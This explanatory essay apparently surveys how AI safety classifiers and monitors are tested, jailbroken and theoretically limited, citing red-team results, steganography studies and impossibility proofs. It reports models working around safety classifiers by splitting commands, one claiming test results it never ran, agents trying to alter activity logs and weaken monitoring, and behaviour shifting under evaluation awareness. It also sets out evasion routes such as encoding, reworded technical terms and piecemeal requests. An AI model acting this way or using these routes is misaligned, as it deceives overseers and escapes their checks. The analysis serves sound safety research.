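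This comparison covers only two models and one heavily defended subject. The institute found it much easier to break safeguards on other subjects, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The seven hours are also spent only once, because the jailbreak can be reused until the company notices and fixes it, so the time per harmful answer may be much lower.

Hours of effort are an imperfect measure because they depend on who is doing the work. Bug-bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, while UK AISI made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Similarly, Anthropic's cascade had earlier withstood a bounty programme but not a group of expert red-teamers with automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

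Using results from a public competition, UK AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how hard they are to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The institute adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack, for instance if it can converse with the attacker in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not understand. This is the same encoding problem as in the Reflex-Guard test, and it could get worse if companies improve their models faster than the small classifiers that monitor them.

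### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a layered monitor of this kind. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a prompt or answer concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second, reasoning model assigns it to a category in a list of cyber threats and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also set the monitor to block some advanced work with defensive uses, unless the user is in its programme for verified defenders.

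The first tier only has to detect whether a text concerns computer security, which is easier than recognising harm. The subject is often obvious even when the purpose is unclear, and the next tier can then consider the purpose. The probe for Fable 5.1 also forwards whatever looks related to cybersecurity. Someone trying to get disguised text past such a system has to hide its whole subject, not just make it sound well-intentioned.

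The design has the usual weakness of a cascade, since text that the first tier classifies as off-topic never reaches the second. Encoding the text, or replacing technical words with innocent ones, could in principle hide the subject from the first tier. OpenAI later added classifiers that use the model's activations, starting with GPT-5.6. These may work better on encoded text if He and colleagues' results on ciphers apply to them, but OpenAI has not broken down its results by type of disguise.

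UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including requests in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. This is useful evidence that the repairs worked, but the final version could still be vulnerable to new attacks. The six-hour result is better evidence of how hard it was to find a new attack, but it applies only to the earlier version.

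Safeguards may have improved since 2025, even though the six-hour result is close to that year's seven-hour result. The 2025 result concerned biology, which companies defend more heavily, and the institute had found other subjects much easier to attack.

According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report by Penligent, a security vendor, UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for that model in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

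### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The June 2026 tests of Fable 5 included both fixed tests, which replay existing attacks, and adaptive tests, in which the attacker can change its approach after each failure. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts at a task, learn when the safeguards had blocked it, and return to an earlier point to try again differently. SC Media reports that this attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8.

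Part of the difference between the fixed and adaptive results may come simply from the number of attempts. If one lucky attempt were enough and all 400 had the same independent chance of success, p, a success rate of 5.4% would mean

1 − (1 − p)^400 = 0.054,

which gives a p of about 0.00014, or one in 7,200. A fixed test of 1,000 prompts with that chance of success would find nothing about 87% of the time. A developer could then report that its safeguards had blocked every known attack, even though a patient attacker would eventually get through. The same calculation gives about one in 480 for Opus 4.8.

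A real attacker also learns from failures, so attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. For example, Zhu and colleagues' automated attack got past Anthropic's exchange classifier far more often than most other jailbreaks they tried. Fixed tests are still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but they are poor evidence that a class of disguise, such as encoding, no longer works in any form.

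Anthropic describes most of the tasks behind the 5.4% figure as simple and unrepresentative of real attacks, and says it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones. By September it had removed two tasks, added seven, and changed the software that grades the results. On the revised test, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

OpenAI uses both kinds of test too. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its comparison version of GPT-5.6. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals therefore fell nearly fivefold. In its discussion of a similar fixed test, OpenAI cautions that attacker models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. To reduce this problem, OpenAI drew half of that test's prompts from an attacker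 it had not used in training. If the same caution applies to the cyber set, the improvement against new attacks would be smaller than the one measured there.

OpenAI's adaptive test is stricter. The attacker converses with the model over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. If the model had an 8.5% chance of failing each of five independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. Both tests ran without the classifiers and monitors that protect the public service, so they measure the model's refusals, not how well OpenAI's monitors recognise disguised text.

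Automated attackers may also have an advantage over people. Anthropic's attacker could continue after hundreds of failures, and nothing in the published description suggests that it risked losing its account. A person who tried this on a live service would leave a long record of blocked requests, which monitoring across conversations could use as evidence. A more realistic test would let the company ban the attacker partway through and count how many harmful answers it had obtained by then.

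## Whether a capable model can disguise its own output

In the tests so far, a person or an automated attacker arranged the disguise. To do the same unprompted, a model would need the ability to write useful content in a hidden form, the inclination to do so, and a recipient who could recover the meaning. Researchers have mostly studied the ability, usually in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

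### Leaving things out of written reasoning

Companies monitor a model's written reasoning because the model may write out a harmful plan before acting on it. Monitoring works less well if the model can keep chosen details out of that reasoning. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, for this ability before releasing it in September 2026.

The model answered hard questions from GPQA and two similar collections while following a simple instruction about its reasoning, such as not to mention a certain word. Its controllability score is the share of responses in which it followed the instruction. Anthropic used two prompts and repeated the test with different amounts of reasoning. One of the prompts came from UK AISI and was better at bringing out this ability in earlier Claude models.

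Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning better than earlier Claude models except Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Calling the evidence weak seems about right, because avoiding a word on request is much easier than concealing a plan, and the score doesn't depend on whether the model answered the question correctly. Mythos 5.1 also did as well as or better than the best earlier Claude models at completing side tasks undetected, though most attempts failed.

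Other companies' models show a similar trend. In the UK AISI study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

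A model is more likely to slip when disguising a longer output. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at each word, it would write 500 words without a slip about 95% of the time, but 20,000 words only about 14% of the time. False positives accumulate over a streaming classifier's repeated checks for the same reason, but here the repetition helps the monitor.

A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning could perhaps plan a disguise without leaving a plan for anyone to read, although the disguised content would still have to appear in the answer. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

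Keeping a secret under questioning seems harder. In an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a test in which another model tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation. None of the recent Claude models could reliably protect the password.

### Hidden messages are easier than hidden reasoning

Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. *NEST* (2026) tested whether 34 models, from older generations to the frontier models of early 2026, could hide their reasoning this way when prompted. Each model had to work out an intermediate result and hide it in a sensible answer to an unrelated question. A separate counting task supplied the numbers, so the model only had to hide them.

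The frontier models could not sustain their reasoning while hiding it. The researchers compared hidden reasoning with filler, meaningless tokens that give a model more processing steps but contain no working. No model did better with hidden reasoning than with filler on any family of tasks. Filler is a low bar, since Anthropic found that it helped Mythos Preview only to a limited extent, apparently because the model could use the extra steps for parallel calculations but not for a chain in which each step builds on the last.

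*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (September 2026) found that newer models have a similar limit but are much better at hiding messages. With one encoding, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash hid symbols from a five-symbol alphabet with 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%, and the text had a low average suspiciousness score of 1.2. For encoded reasoning, models reached high accuracy only with obvious encodings, including one that the model had designed itself.

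The suspiciousness scores came from a strong language model that had not been told about the encoding. A low score therefore means the text would not look odd to an uninformed reader. According to the paper, a monitor given a description of the encoding could decode some of the messages directly.

Hiding a few symbols is also much easier than hiding a useful set of instructions. A symbol chosen from a set of five carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. English carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 300-word passage of about 1,800 characters would need around 780 symbols even with ideal compression. If the 87% success rate applies to each symbol separately, about 100 of them would be wrong. Correcting these errors would take more symbols, and so a longer cover text. By this estimate, a model like Gemini 3.5 Flash could pass on a name or a yes-or-no signal, but probably not a long technical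 procedure. Stronger models may do better.

Zhu and colleagues' tests with ciphers showed that the most capable models can lose much less accuracy with encodings that don't look like ordinary text. A classifier may not be able to decode such text, but it can detect that the text is unreadable. An operator could therefore block unexplained coded text, though this would also block some legitimate uses of encoded data.

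### Why an answer is different from reasoning

Studies of hidden reasoning may understate the risk that a model can disguise its output. Written reasoning has to help the model work out the next step, while an answer only has to deliver a finished result. A model could therefore reason in plain text, or without writing anything, and encode only the conclusion. Disguising an answer is thus more like sending a hidden message, which models do fairly well, than like hiding reasoning.

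Controllability scores for reasoning may also understate a model's ability to disguise its answers. Anthropic tries not to train the content of a model's reasoning directly, although a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them. Developers train answers directly for accuracy, tone and format. A model therefore probably has more control over its answers than over its reasoning, so a low controllability score would not show that it can't disguise an answer.

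Other differences make an answer harder to disguise than reasoning. The controllability test rewards a model for leaving details out of its reasoning, which the model can often do and still finish the task. A model disguising a harmful answer has to keep the harmful content, because the recipient needs it, and change its form instead.

The recipient of a disguised answer also has to know how to decode it. Hidden reasoning avoids this problem because the same model writes and uses the text. If an encoding is obvious enough for a user to recognise and decode, a classifier could recognise it too.

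The accuracy figures for hidden messages come from encodings that the experimenters or the model specified in advance, so they do not show that two copies of a model could settle on a code without communicating first. Another copy of the same model might still be able to read a code that nobody has explained to it. That possibility matters most where models pass text to one another, and less in a chat with a person.

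### What a model's activations might reveal

Reading a model's activations is the most promising defence when the conversation contains no clue. Activations can reveal harm that the visible text hides, as probes by He and colleagues showed with newly learned ciphers.

Anthropic found other cases where the activations of an early version of Mythos 5.1 held information missing from its text. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes the activations at one token in words. In one coding session, the model could not run code but wrote that one of its two programs had won decisively in its test runs. The tool's description of the activations at the tokens of that claim included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other transcripts, the model described an action as routine while the tool's descriptions indicated that the action was wrong or against the rules.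 Some of those actions bypassed a control.

These examples do not give a detection rate, because Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The examples it describes involve misleading statements in ordinary language, not coded text, and nobody had trained the model to hide from the tool. A streaming classifier would also have to turn this kind of information into a score and compare it with a threshold, which is the step where typing errors hurt David and colleagues' probe.

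The activations may also represent the meaning only part of the time. If a model has already worked out the coded text in its reasoning, it may only have to copy that text into the answer, and the activations during copying could contain little about the meaning. A probe that also covered the reasoning would have a chance to detect the meaning earlier. If the coded text came from a file or another program, the model might never represent its meaning at all, though it would then be relaying text it had not disguised itself.

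The original model's activations might be more useful to a monitor when the answer is disguised than when it is plain text. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors did nearly as well with activations from a copy of the model that read the finished text, but did not test coded answers. A copy given the answer without the key might not recover what the original model had represented while writing it. A test on disguised answers would show whether probes have an advantage here that text classifiers cannot match.

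Jordan Taylor, the UK AISI study's first author, thinks researchers can usually find goals deliberately built into a model, including by examining its internals, at least when the model is aware of those goals. Taylor gave this as a personal opinion and added that finding them may be unusually easy today compared with doing so in more capable models.

### Little evidence that models do it unprompted

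There appears to be no published evidence of a deployed model disguising its output from a streaming classifier on its own initiative. In the closest cases, models got around other kinds of control.

Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's use inside the company and found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored completions. In some of these cases, the model split up a command so that a check for fixed patterns would not match it. This is boundary splitting, and the model did it without a user asking for harmful content. But the check seems to have guarded the model's actions on a computer, not the text of an answer. Anthropic judged that the workarounds served the user's task and not a separate goal, and it found no long-term strategic attempts to evade oversight.

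OpenAI has reported related behaviour in its agents, which, according to 凤凰网科技, tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

The Anthropic cases suggest how a model might come to disguise an answer without any harmful aim. If a classifier kept blocking legitimate security work, the model might try other wordings until one got through. The user would get harmless help, but the model would have got past the classifier. Training could encourage this if it rewarded finished tasks while a classifier was blocking some of them. Frequent false positives would then annoy users and also give the model more occasions to look for a way around the classifier.

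Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview hid information in its reasoning without being asked to. It replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. A paraphrase would probably have destroyed information hidden in the exact wording, so the model does not seem to have relied on any. The test covered only maths, where the model had no reason to hide anything.

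The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because monitors are most likely to miss the disguises that work best, and a very rare behaviour may not occur during testing. If a model disguised 1 answer in 100,000, a test of 4,000 answers would contain no examples about 96% of the time. To check whether models could deliberately keep to a low rate, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the prompt provided neither an obvious source of randomness nor a working procedure, none of the models took the action in 4,000 attempts.

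Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model concluded from internal readouts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice Mythos 5.2 made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that it is unclear what the figure means and that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a clean test result is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

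Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. The evidence supports both statements. Current models can hide short messages and are getting better at controlling what they write, but researchers have not shown that a model can hide a long, accurate answer in ordinary-looking text without first agreeing on a code with the recipient.

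## What mathematics says about the limits of output filters

A test can only show how a filter handles the disguises that somebody tried. In three theoretical papers, researchers try to prove limits that hold for every filter of a given kind. The filters they study read finished text, but the limits also apply to streaming classifiers, because a classifier that has seen part of an answer has no more information than one that has seen all of it.

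### Predicting what a program will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines an output filter using a set P of permitted texts, chosen by the operator. The filter passes a text unchanged if it belongs to P, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as a refusal. Membership in P can depend only on the text's characters (a syntactic rule, such as a ban on certain words) or on its meaning (a semantic rule, such as a ban on instructions for committing crimes). Frost's guarantee for pattern filters applies only to syntactic rules.

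The first result is about answers that contain computer programs. Suppose an operator wants to ban every program that would ever delete a file. Given any program Q that deletes nothing, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if Q finishes, so a checker that was always right about deletion could determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Such problems are called undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

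Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. The theorem also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Antivirus software is useful despite its mistakes, and a cautious filter could block any program it cannot verify. Instructions in ordinary language, which made up most of the harmful answers in Anthropic's weapons tests, are not programs in the theorem's sense.

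### Any text could be a coded message

The second result does apply to texts of limited length. Let g be a reversible code, so anyone who knows it can turn the coded text g(x) back into x. Glukhov and colleagues require a semantic filter to treat x and g(x) alike for any user who can decode g(x), so if x is forbidden, g(x) is too. They also assume that the model can apply any code the user describes. They prove that if the filter checks only the answer and cannot determine which codes the user has, P must contain either every text or none.

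For any permitted text a and forbidden text b, some reversible code turns b into a. A user who receives a might have that code and could then recover b, so the filter has to forbid a as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

The mathematical argument against output filters depends on treating a user who might have the code like one who does. A weather report could be a weapon recipe in code, but nearly all weather reports are only about the weather, and a filter that takes probabilities into account can let them through. A code that turns one particular recipe into one particular weather report must also contain much of the recipe already, so a user who could supply the code would have little left to learn. A user who doesn't know the recipe needs a general rule that works on any text, and such rules tend to produce either gibberish, which a filter can detect, or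 a cover text much longer than the message.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not cover filters that read the request together with the answer. The theorem is a more general version of the earlier problem with the 1,000 identical paragraphs. They add that a user could describe the code as a program, and that predicting what a program does is undecidable. But a classifier doesn't have to predict what the program does. Anthropic's first input classifier blocked attempts to set up a cipher without working out what it would produce.

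### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a problem that remains even if the filter judges every single answer correctly. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e_1, …, e_n),

where e_1 to e_n are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. A user can request each piece in a separate conversation. In the earlier example of the woman's name, street and empty house, S is the knowledge that all three belong together. Each answer really is in P, so the filter makes no mistake at any point. Syntactic filters have the same problem.

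The user has to know S, though, which can be hard. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but the letters are useless to someone who does not know how to arrange them. The danger is greatest when the user understands the overall plan but lacks only some specialist parts, as in the divided work that Trajectory Labs tried on Fable 5.1.

In theory, any two different permitted answers are enough to extract a forbidden text, because the choice between them can convey one bit. This would be very slow, since at eight bits per character a passage of 1,800 characters would take 14,400 answers, and a company that monitors whole accounts would have a good chance of noticing. The method also works only if no filter blocks the requests.

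The exception is a service with a short list of approved requests and answers. If the operator has checked every combination, no forbidden text can result. Glukhov and colleagues admit that such a model is little more than a lookup table, which might be enough for booking appointments but not for a general assistant. For other systems, they recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic now do something similar with accounts.

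### Measuring a leak in bits

If harmless answers can add up, an operator would like to know how much each one gives away. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure based on what the user believes. Let p be the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leak is

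p′ × log₂(p′/p),

measured in bits. The logarithm depends only on the ratio, so by itself it would treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 like a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying by p′ separates them. The first leaks about 0.03 bits and leaves the user almost as ignorant as before, while the second leaks about 2.9.

Suppose an assistant knows which of eight restaurants Maya's friends have booked for her surprise party, and must not tell her. Maya thinks all eight are equally likely. She asks whether the restaurant is north of the river, whether it serves pizza and whether it has a garden, and each answer halves the list.

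| Answers so far | Probability of the right restaurant | Total leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 0.25 bits |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × log₂ 4 = 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 1 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits |

None of the three answers names the restaurant, and together they identify it.

Glukhov and colleagues define a safe filter as one that keeps the average leak below a limit, whatever the user asks and whichever of a given set of beliefs the user starts with. They show that with a limit of ε per answer, k answers leak at most kε, plus an extra amount if the answers still depend on one another once the secret is known. In Maya's case the restaurant determines all three answers, so the extra amount is zero.

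Her case also shows how easily an operator could choose the wrong ε. An operator who based ε on the first answer, which leaks 0.25 bits, would calculate a limit of 0.75 bits for three answers, but the three answers leak 3 bits in total. The operator also has to consider the starting beliefs of someone who has already narrowed the list to two restaurants, because one more answer leaks a full bit to that person. Setting ε to 1 gives a limit of 3 bits for three answers, which matches the actual leak.

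### What the guarantee costs

One way to enforce such a limit is to withhold answers at random. The filter returns the real answer with probability

t = ε / (largest possible leak from one answer),

or always, if that ratio is above 1, and otherwise returns an empty reply. If Maya's friends want a limit of 0.1 bits per answer and the largest possible leak is 1 bit, t is 0.1. The guarantee for three questions is then 0.3 bits, and the actual average is about 0.09.

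The drawback is that the assistant ignores nine questions out of ten. A guest who asks whether the restaurant serves vegetarian food has the same 10% chance of a reply as Maya, because the filter cannot distinguish their purposes. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness on such questions falls to exactly the fraction t.

Their more general result shows that any filter with this guarantee also limits what an honest user can learn. The closer the user's question is to a forbidden one, the less the model can help. The model can still be very useful on unrelated subjects, or when its answers make people more confident of something permitted.

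The guarantee also depends on how many questions are asked. If Maya asks each question ten times and the filter makes a new random choice each time, she has about a 28% chance of getting all three answers. After those 30 attempts, the limit has risen to 3 bits, which is too high to protect anything. An operator therefore has to restrict how often one person can ask, but someone with several accounts can get around that.

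In a test with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, Glukhov and colleagues found that an automated system asking innocent-looking questions gained more information than an established jailbreak method and triggered the filter less often. The difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. The leak is easy to calculate for multiple-choice questions, but for a real model, nobody knows every potential attacker's beliefs or the most revealing possible question, so an operator could not set t with confidence. The measure is better suited to comparing safeguards in a test than to guaranteeing safety in a live service.

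### Prompts that a weaker filter cannot recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a different kind of limit. Its main result concerns prompts and relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a chosen number of steps, t, to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known kind uses a number n that is the product of two large primes. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, but anyone else has to carry out the steps one after another.

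Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a model and a second source of prompts that make the model behave harmfully. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones, because the harmful request is locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

In the theorem, a "much faster" filter is one whose running time grows more slowly than t^c, where t is the model's running time and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that the proof does not specify. If c were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have well under a million. The theorem does not cover a filter that always takes a fixed share of the model's time, even a thousandth. Such a filter would probably still fail on a puzzle that needs nearly all the model's time, but the proof does not establish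 this.

Two other results cover much stronger filters, including ones slower than the model, but they apply only if the model holds a secret. The table also includes the result on outputs. "Any feasible filter" means one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters ruled out | What else the proof needs |
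|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles based on RSA numbers such as n | Those much faster than the model | A model built to solve the puzzle |
| Prompts | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Any feasible filter | A secret key shared by the model and the attacker |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption | Any feasible filter | A model that holds a private key |
| Prompts and answers together | Time-lock puzzles based on RSA numbers | Any feasible filter | A malicious model, and harm that the filter has no practical way to test for |

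The proofs show that such models can exist, but they do not establish that any deployed model is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses have become practical before. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that exploited a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will always work, but it does not show that an attacker can use this particular weakness against today's models.

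The main result also does not rule out using an output classifier as a defense. Once the model has unlocked the request, it answers as if the user had asked openly. If the answer is in plain language, the classifier can still block it.

### Harm that nobody can test for

The result on outputs is stronger in one respect, because it covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer and run for longer than the model does. Ball and colleagues define harm with a harmfulness oracle, a function that gives every answer a score of zero or more. The oracle represents what would happen if someone acted on the answer. The filter and the model may have learned from examples of its scores, but neither can use it to score a new answer.

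One proof shows that for any model whose answers vary enough, there is a malicious model of similar speed, and a matching oracle that rates the malicious model's answers as harmful. No feasible filter can distinguish those answers from the original model's. In the proof, the harmful content is locked inside an ordinary-looking answer, and the oracle can open it because the definition places no limit on how much computation the oracle does.

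This applies poorly to a user who wants weapon instructions, because the user also has to recover the content. If recovering it takes more computation than any feasible filter could do, the user cannot do it either. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but it would rule out only filters too fast to solve it. That version is more realistic, since a user can spend a day on an answer that a streaming classifier has to judge in milliseconds. It still requires a model that hides content in ordinary text, and there is little evidence that deployed models do so unprompted.

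The theorem better describes harm that appears only when someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. The recipient doesn't need to decode the plan, and a filter might have to predict its effects to flag it. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in the text.

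The mathematical work also covers filters that rewrite prompts, as normalisation does, and links them to watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify text as coming from a particular model. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a hidden harmful request. Replacing look-alike letters is therefore not a general defence, because the request can be hidden in the choice of words.

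### Do recent discoveries undermine the proofs?

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems are hard. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a long list of simple logical conditions. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. Ignoring constants, that is about 10^165 steps for 1,000 variables, which is far too many for any computer to run.

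None of the theorems by Ball and colleagues assumes the hypothesis. They require certain problems to have no feasible solution, and exp(n/√log n) still grows faster than any fixed power of n. One-way functions would be impossible if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP.

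A later discovery may matter more. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, but did not name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as telling people to assume that anything using RSA is affected.

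If the weakness lets someone find the two primes behind n efficiently, a filter could use the same shortcut as the puzzle's creator, and the proofs based on RSA puzzles would fail. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the weakness allows this. The result that uses a shared secret would still hold because it needs only one-way functions. The public-key result should also hold, since it does not depend on RSA specifically, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new post-quantum standards are unaffected.

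Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which belong to the same family as the main post-quantum methods. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their main theorem can use these puzzles. Their proof requires the puzzle to look like random data, and they have shown how to do this only for RSA-based puzzles. If an assumption behind the proof were broken, filtering would no longer be proven impossible, but we still wouldn't have a filter that works.

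### Which filters escape the theorems

Reading the model's activations is the clearest way around these limits, because all three papers treat the model as a closed box. A probe has access to the model's computation, so it does not have to solve a puzzle that the model has already solved. Only a company that runs the model can use probes this way, and they can still fail even though the theorem does not cover them, as Google's results with reworded attacks show. A probe may also find nothing if the model does not represent the consequences of its answer, as in the business plan example.

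The main result on prompts does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but running one can roughly double the computation. Ball and colleagues object that an operator who had such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would otherwise have to explain why the filter deserves more trust. The objection is weaker when the main threat is the user, because the operator could train a copy of the same model only to judge exchanges, and the user would have to deceive both copies. A cascade gives up some of this protection.

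A filter can permit only text that it can read and classifies as harmless, rather than meet the 2023 requirement that it treat a text and every possible coding of it alike. This stops codes that look like codes but also blocks some legitimate encoded data. The results of Ball and colleagues still apply, because their hidden messages look like ordinary writing. Those messages are encoded in the choice among many plausible wordings, so short or standardised answers leave little room for them, but such answers are also less useful.

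Undecidability rules out only perfect filters, not those allowed to make some errors. But allowing errors does not help against prompts hidden by cryptography. The filter can hardly distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, so blocking 90% of them would mean blocking about 90% of the innocent ones too. A low average error rate gives no protection against such prompts, because the attacker chooses which prompts to send.

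None of the theorems measures how many hours an attacker needs, so they are all compatible with safeguards that raise the effort from minutes to hours or limit how many questions an account can ask. The leakage bound supports limiting questions, since the permitted leak grows with each one. Customers lose privacy when such safeguards require the company to keep and compare their conversations.

An attack could take much less effort if the attacker can also train the model. In the proofs by Ball and colleagues, prompts are easy to disguise because somebody has already built a model that can decode them. Ordinary users have to find a disguise that the existing model can already decode, and red-teamers spend their hours on that search. A customer with access to fine-tuning may be able to teach the model a private code, as the research on Trojan-Speak found, so an operator who relies on attacks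 being laborious also has to restrict or monitor fine-tuning.
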